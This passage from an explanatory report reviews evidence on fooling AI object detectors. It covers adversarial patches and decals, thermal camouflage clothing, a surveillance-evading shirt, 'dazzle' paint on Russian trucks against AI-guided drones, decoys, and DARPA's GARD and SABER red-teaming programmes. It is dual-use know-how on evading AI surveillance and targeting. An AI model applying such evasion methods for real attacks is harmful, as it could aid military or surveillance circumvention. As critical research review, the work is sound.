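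The mismatch in scale is probably the most important difference. Hartnett and colleagues optimised some patches on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide would therefore cover 48 metres, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. When they digitally shrank a patch to 89.5% of its original size, its effect disappeared. A patch they optimised to tolerate anything from half to double size did no better, but a factor of 40 is far outside that range.

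Hartnett and colleagues also photographed the prints up close with a phone. The detector drew false boxes on the prints but none on a blank wall, so printing alone hadn't destroyed the pattern's effect. It drew no false boxes in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, which suggests that scale or lighting caused the failure.

Du and colleagues optimised their patches on images of the places where they later filmed, which made the test much easier. Their result shows that a printed patch can work when the attacker knows the detector, the location and the approximate camera height. Hartnett and colleagues tested patches in an unfamiliar setting, which is closer to what most attackers would face, but skipped most of the preparation that makes patches robust. Neither test shows how a well-prepared patch would perform in an unfamiliar place. Hartnett and colleagues also point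 out that patches should be compared with ordinary camouflage and decoys, which may be easier to use, but they didn't make that comparison.

### Matched controls and a null result

Shrestha and colleagues tried to remove some of this uncertainty by building the physical limits into the optimisation. They made two decals with identical settings, except that one could use evenly spaced digital colours and the other only colours measured from their printer. They repeated each optimisation from three random starting points and tested the results on 11 models, using 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles not used in the optimisation.

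For each view, they also pasted on a control, an unoptimised decal of the same size. (The abstract calls the control "optimized", but the methods section shows that it isn't.) Net success is the optimised decal's success rate minus the control's. For the first of the three runs, the table shows how often each detector missed a vehicle that it had found without a decal.

| Detector | Control | Optimised, digital colours | Optimised, printer's colours |
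|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

No detector had a net success rate above 2.6 vehicles in 100. The control accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the raw success rate.

The decals did better against segmentation models, where net success reached 0.596. That figure is a poor guide to the other models, because it comes from one that found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. Over the three runs, restricting the colours to those the printer could produce made the decal stronger against three of the six standard segmentation models and weaker against two of the four detectors. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether duller colours or a smaller palette could explain these effects, and found that neither did.

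A decal also has to work on many vehicles and from many viewpoints, because an attacker outdoors can't print a new one for every frame of video. This requirement makes it much less effective. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, it defeated the segmentation model every time. A single decal meant for all vehicles succeeded in 42% of the same images.

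For the physical test, the researchers printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them indoors and on a driveway. A small model photographed from close by fills as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from further away, so they converted each distance into an equivalent drone height. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with one photograph of the vehicle with the decal and one without, and 21 pairs fell within the range of heights in the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the decal.

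If the decal's true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. That chance is 5% when p is 0.133, so the test can rule out only rates above 0.133 with 95% confidence. It can't rule out the 0.121 predicted by the simulation, since a decal with that rate would be expected to succeed two or three times in 21 trials but would still have about a 7% chance of never succeeding. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. Counting each position as one trial raises the limit to about 0.35.

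This null result is therefore weak evidence that detectors are safe. The decal was expected to fail about seven times in eight, so its failure is a poor guide to how a stronger one would do. Die-cast models also can't reproduce the paint, glare, haze and movement of a real scene, and Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors. They estimate that telling a success rate of 0.121 from zero would take around 100 usable pairs. The decal did succeed in one of the photographs they excluded, taken from too close, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356.

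### Clothing for thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat, so designers have to replace coloured ink with materials that change how warm a surface looks. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) used aerogel, a very light insulating material, to make a shirt with a pattern like a QR code. A program chose which squares of a 20-by-20 grid to insulate. In physical tests, the shirt lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6%, while a random pattern lowered it by 28.3% and a fully insulated shirt by only 22.8%.

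Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, moved the insulation inside the clothes so that the clothes look ordinary to a normal camera. They optimised the position and angle of each square on a 3D model of a person, using heat patterns from thermal photographs taken by day and night. The clothes fooled YOLOv9 in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors. With randomly placed squares, the rates were 26.53% and 23.03%.

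The optimised layout therefore added about 54 percentage points in both settings. This is the strongest evidence from these outdoor experiments that the design itself fools a detector, because the controls were also real garments. A camera may also capture large squares in two shades more accurately than a finely coloured decal, because they have little fine detail to lose.

Some detectors combine thermal and ordinary images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing meant to work against both kinds of image at once. Volunteers wore it in 116 videos, alongside people in ordinary clothes and in clothes with random patterns, and it evaded several of these combined detectors.

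### A shirt in front of a screen

In 2026 the artist Simon Weckert made a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin. The cameras' software analyses people's behaviour. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter describes trying the shirt. A screen showed the reporter inside a green box labelled "PERSON". The box vanished when the reporter held up the shirt, came back when the shirt was out of the way, and vanished again on the second try.

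The demonstration shows that the effect can occur with a real camera, on at least one model and in one setting. Because the box came and went with the shirt, the detector probably wasn't failing at random. But without a count of successes and failures, nobody can tell how often the shirt works when the wearer turns, walks away or steps into the shade. The reporter also doesn't mention holding up an ordinary shirt as a control.

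The demonstrations of Simon Weckert's camouflage shirt used a generic, open-source YOLO detector, and Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that the results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Weckert makes no claim about the Berlin system, which outsiders can't test and whose manufacturer, according to the artist, remains secret. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* makes a much broader claim, that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt.

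## Battlefield reports and military testing

With the Berlin shirt, the reporter could watch the detection box vanish on a screen. The photographs of striped Russian trucks that spread on social media from late May 2026 show the paint but can't show how a Ukrainian drone's detector scored it.

### The striped trucks

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extend over the wheels and tyres. The painters seem to have added white, and perhaps some black, over the usual dark green.

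In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, a Russian blogger says the stripes are an attempt to confuse the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that uses AI in the last phase of its flight. Ukraine has used Hornets against supply routes since the spring. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, Russian forces had been able to organise their supplies 30 to 120 kilometres behind the front, out of range of small attack drones.

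The paint could work without being optimised. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy points out in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that Russian vehicles often share the same colours and markings, which a model learns to associate with them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the stripes push the trucks out of distribution. A truck goes undetected if its score falls below the confidence threshold, as truck C's did in the earlier example, even if the detector doesn't mistake it for something else.

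Newdick thinks the stripes would help mainly while a drone searches for targets on its own, and less during the final approach, when a person is often watching. People notice a striped truck much more easily than a green one.

Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera, because paint doesn't hide a warm engine. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London was less sure, since some paints also reduce the heat a vehicle gives off.

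### Retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life". In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he estimates that developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a model, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. The experts who spoke to Chapple for *Zebra Trucks* agreed that vivid patterns don't stay effective for long.

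Newdick notes that Ukrainian developers can train models in a digital environment, where they could paint simulated trucks with stripes that nobody has used yet. They may therefore not have to wait for thousands of photographs. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that many Ukrainian drones carry small models that developers can retrain quickly and run on cheap chips.

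Painting one truck is cheap, but the Russians have to repaint every truck each time they change the pattern, while a software update can deliver a retrained model to many drones. A retrained detector might find striped trucks more easily than plain ones because, as Newdick says, nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on stripes may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. Retraining a model to miss fewer trucks could therefore cause more false alarms, including some that mistake civilians for targets.

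### What the reports can show

No public data measure whether the stripes protect trucks. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the paint won't prevent strikes "in any way" (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026), but he has an obvious interest in saying so and gives no figures. The Russian Telegram channel Military Informant also doubted that the stripes would affect current drones, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). This is also only an opinion, but it carries a little more weight because a pro-Russian channel has no reason to belittle a Russian idea.

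Another Russian channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80%. That figure doesn't show whether the stripes work, which would require comparing striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The American figures for dazzle-painted ships in the First World War lacked the same comparison, because they included no rate for plain ships. Even a large collection of strike videos would be misleading, because nobody would think to publish footage of a drone flying past a striped truck without flagging it.

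Much the same is true of the car tyres that Russia began laying on its bombers around August 2023. Newdick's publication, TWZ, suggested at the time that the tyres could confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation. It supports the idea that tyres can disrupt vision models, but Moore was giving an example in a talk about AI and data, and gave no count of missiles that missed.

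### Errors that a human operator can catch

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a human always authorises drone strikes. A Hornet's operator can confirm or change the targets that the software picks out. The AI on the Bumblebee, another American drone, similarly identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to its maker cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

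This arrangement protects against false targets much better than against missed ones. Suppose 100 trucks drive past, and the detector draws boxes around 60 of them and around 20 other objects. A perfect operator would reject all 20 false targets and raise precision from 75% to 100%. Recall would stay at 60%, because the detector never flagged the other 40 trucks for the operator to review.

An operator watching the whole picture could still spot a truck without a box, and stripes would make that easier. But Euromaidan Press also reports that one person can supervise several Hornets, and operators must depend more on the boxes as they follow more video feeds. So the stripes are most likely to work where the software does most of the searching. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) predicts that such tricks are likely to become common as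 AI takes over more of the work from remote pilots.

A person can also accept a false target. An operator who sees an inflatable tank through the same small, distant camera as the detector has no extra information except how tanks usually behave.

### Decoy drones and the cost of shooting them down

The best-documented decoys of the war deceive radar rather than cameras. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector, which sends them back the way they came. The lens gives a small drone about as strong an echo as an armed one without making the radar malfunction, just as an inflatable tank can fool an image detector that is working correctly.

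*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in some attacks, and puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. If a defender fired one $500,000 missile at each of 50 decoys, it would spend $25 million to destroy decoys worth less than $500,000. Fifty of Ukraine's Sting interceptor drones, at about $2,500 each, would cost $125,000, which might be less than the attacker spent. These sums assume every shot hits and leave out the time crews spend on decoys while armed drones get closer.

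Maurin judges a decoy by whether it makes the enemy spend more on it than the deceiver did, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. A decoy can do both even if it fools the enemy only briefly.

The evidence that decoys can deceive target-classification software is much weaker. Maurin's main example is a fake radio call at Pokrovsk in January 2025, which drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker in view of a Ukrainian drone. That was a human reaction, and Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also expects that a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to label it as a fake, so decoys may stop working as quickly as paint does. This is unusually frank for the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

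### Combining sensors

A second kind of sensor can expose both painted trucks and decoys, but how much it helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' results. In the hypothetical example below, the ordinary camera often misses a striped truck that the thermal camera detects, while an unheated inflatable truck often registers as a real truck on the ordinary camera but not on the thermal one. The example assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent.

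| Object | Ordinary camera flags it | Thermal camera flags it | Alarm if either flags it | Alarm only if both flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped truck | 60% | 80% | 92% | 48% |
| Inflatable truck | 90% | 10% | 91% | 9% |

Raising an alarm when either camera flags an object catches most of the striped trucks but also flags most of the decoys. Requiring both cameras to agree rejects the decoys but misses more than half of the trucks. A better system would treat disagreement as a warning and trigger a closer look, which takes time.

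The errors may not be independent, either. A heater inside a decoy could fool the thermal camera as well, and researchers have already made clothing that works against both visible and thermal imaging.

### Marines in a cardboard box and a confident targeting model

People can fool a detector without using an optimised pattern. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detector on a group of US Marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the detector unnoticed, and it missed all of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

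The Marines fooled the model without having access to it. They had seen that it learned what a walking person looks like, so they avoided looking like one. A human guard would have noticed a moving cardboard box at once, but a guard who waited for the software to raise an alarm would have missed it. This is an anecdote about one early system, and the engineers could presumably have quickly added somersaults to the training data.

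In the other case, a model failed without anyone trying to deceive it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting model that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When it was given images from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident in its answers. Raising the confidence threshold does little to filter out errors like these, because the wrong answers score as highly as the right ones, and an operator who trusts the score would have no reason to check them.

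### GARD and the testing of defences

From 2019 to 2024, DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) paid researchers to build defences and common tools for testing them. The Armory testbed lets researchers run the same attacks on different defences under the same conditions. The APRICOT dataset contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, so they test for false alarms rather than missed objects.

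One common defence is adversarial training. At each step, the program attacks its own current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the model's error on image x with correct label y, and the maximum is over all the changes δ that the designers allow. A model trained against faint noise may still fail on a bright patch, because the patch was not among those changes.

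Other defences detect the patch itself. A second network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and the program blanks them out before the detector runs. This removes the optimised design, but part of the object remains covered, much as it would be with a control patch.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classify an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical strip, and count each result as a vote for a label. If the strips are 4 pixels wide and start at every pixel column, a patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most 20 + 4 − 1 = 23 of them. Each affected strip can switch one vote from the correct label to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. A patch of that width therefore can't overturn a lead of more than 46 votes, whatever its design. However,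 the guarantee covers a single label for a whole image, while a detector has to find many objects of different sizes.

Defences without a guarantee need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Older patches, made without that knowledge, barely test it. Against a network that removes patches, for example, the attacker can add a term to the loss that rewards patches the network fails to mark. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them worked mainly by making it hard to calculate which way to change each pixel. The three researchers estimated that direction in other ways, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

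### European research

The European military research described earlier has focused on making camouflage. Adhikari and colleagues worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a large defence branch, and the Voronoi patterns came from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB. Without field trials, neither group's results can establish how useful such patterns would be to an army.

### SABER

DARPA started its next programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), because little of the earlier evidence came from realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* argues that researchers have usually tested attacks with far more control than a battlefield would allow, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown". Through the programme, DARPA aims to build a red team that can attack complete military systems in the settings where soldiers would use them.

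*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), lists eight points at which an enemy could interfere with a battlefield AI system. For example, an enemy could place a patch in the scene, jam a sensor, break into a database, or arrange the scene so that the system later trains on misleading pictures. Retraining on battlefield photographs to counter new camouflage therefore carries a risk, because the enemy can choose what to put in front of the camera. SABER's red team can combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, as long as the attack makes the AI fail.

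The 24-month programme begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with a self-driving ground vehicle and nine with a drone, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. That leaves about two months to write up the lessons. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle as it crosses rough ground, and to make the drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle may carry optical and thermal cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and GPS, so fooling one camera may not be enough.

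Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An attack that slows the vehicle to 6 km/h for the same time and money gives 1/0.55, or about 1.82, an improvement of 27%.

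The programme's target is a 20% improvement by the third of four experiments, with a further goal of 40% by the fourth. In this example, the red team could also meet the 20% target by making the original attack 30% quicker and cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further. R would then rise because the attack was easier to mount, even though it did no more damage. Anyone judging how far to trust the vehicle would need to see P separately.

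DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access to almost none. That should show how much an attack's success depends on inside knowledge, which the outdoor tests by Du and colleagues and by Hartnett and colleagues could not show. The exercises will also take into account the decisions of the system's human supervisor. SABER doesn't fund defences, but the red team will share what it learns with the teams that operate the vehicles.

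Three contractors have been publicly named so far. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems, and a BidPulsar (2026) page with the same title lists one of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin. Both awards are dated 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company. All three firms have a stake in the programme's success.

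If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercises will run until about the end of February 2027 and the drone exercises until November. DARPA has not published any results. Participants need a Secret clearance, and the agency must approve anything they publish, so the most realistic tests of these attacks may stay out of public view.
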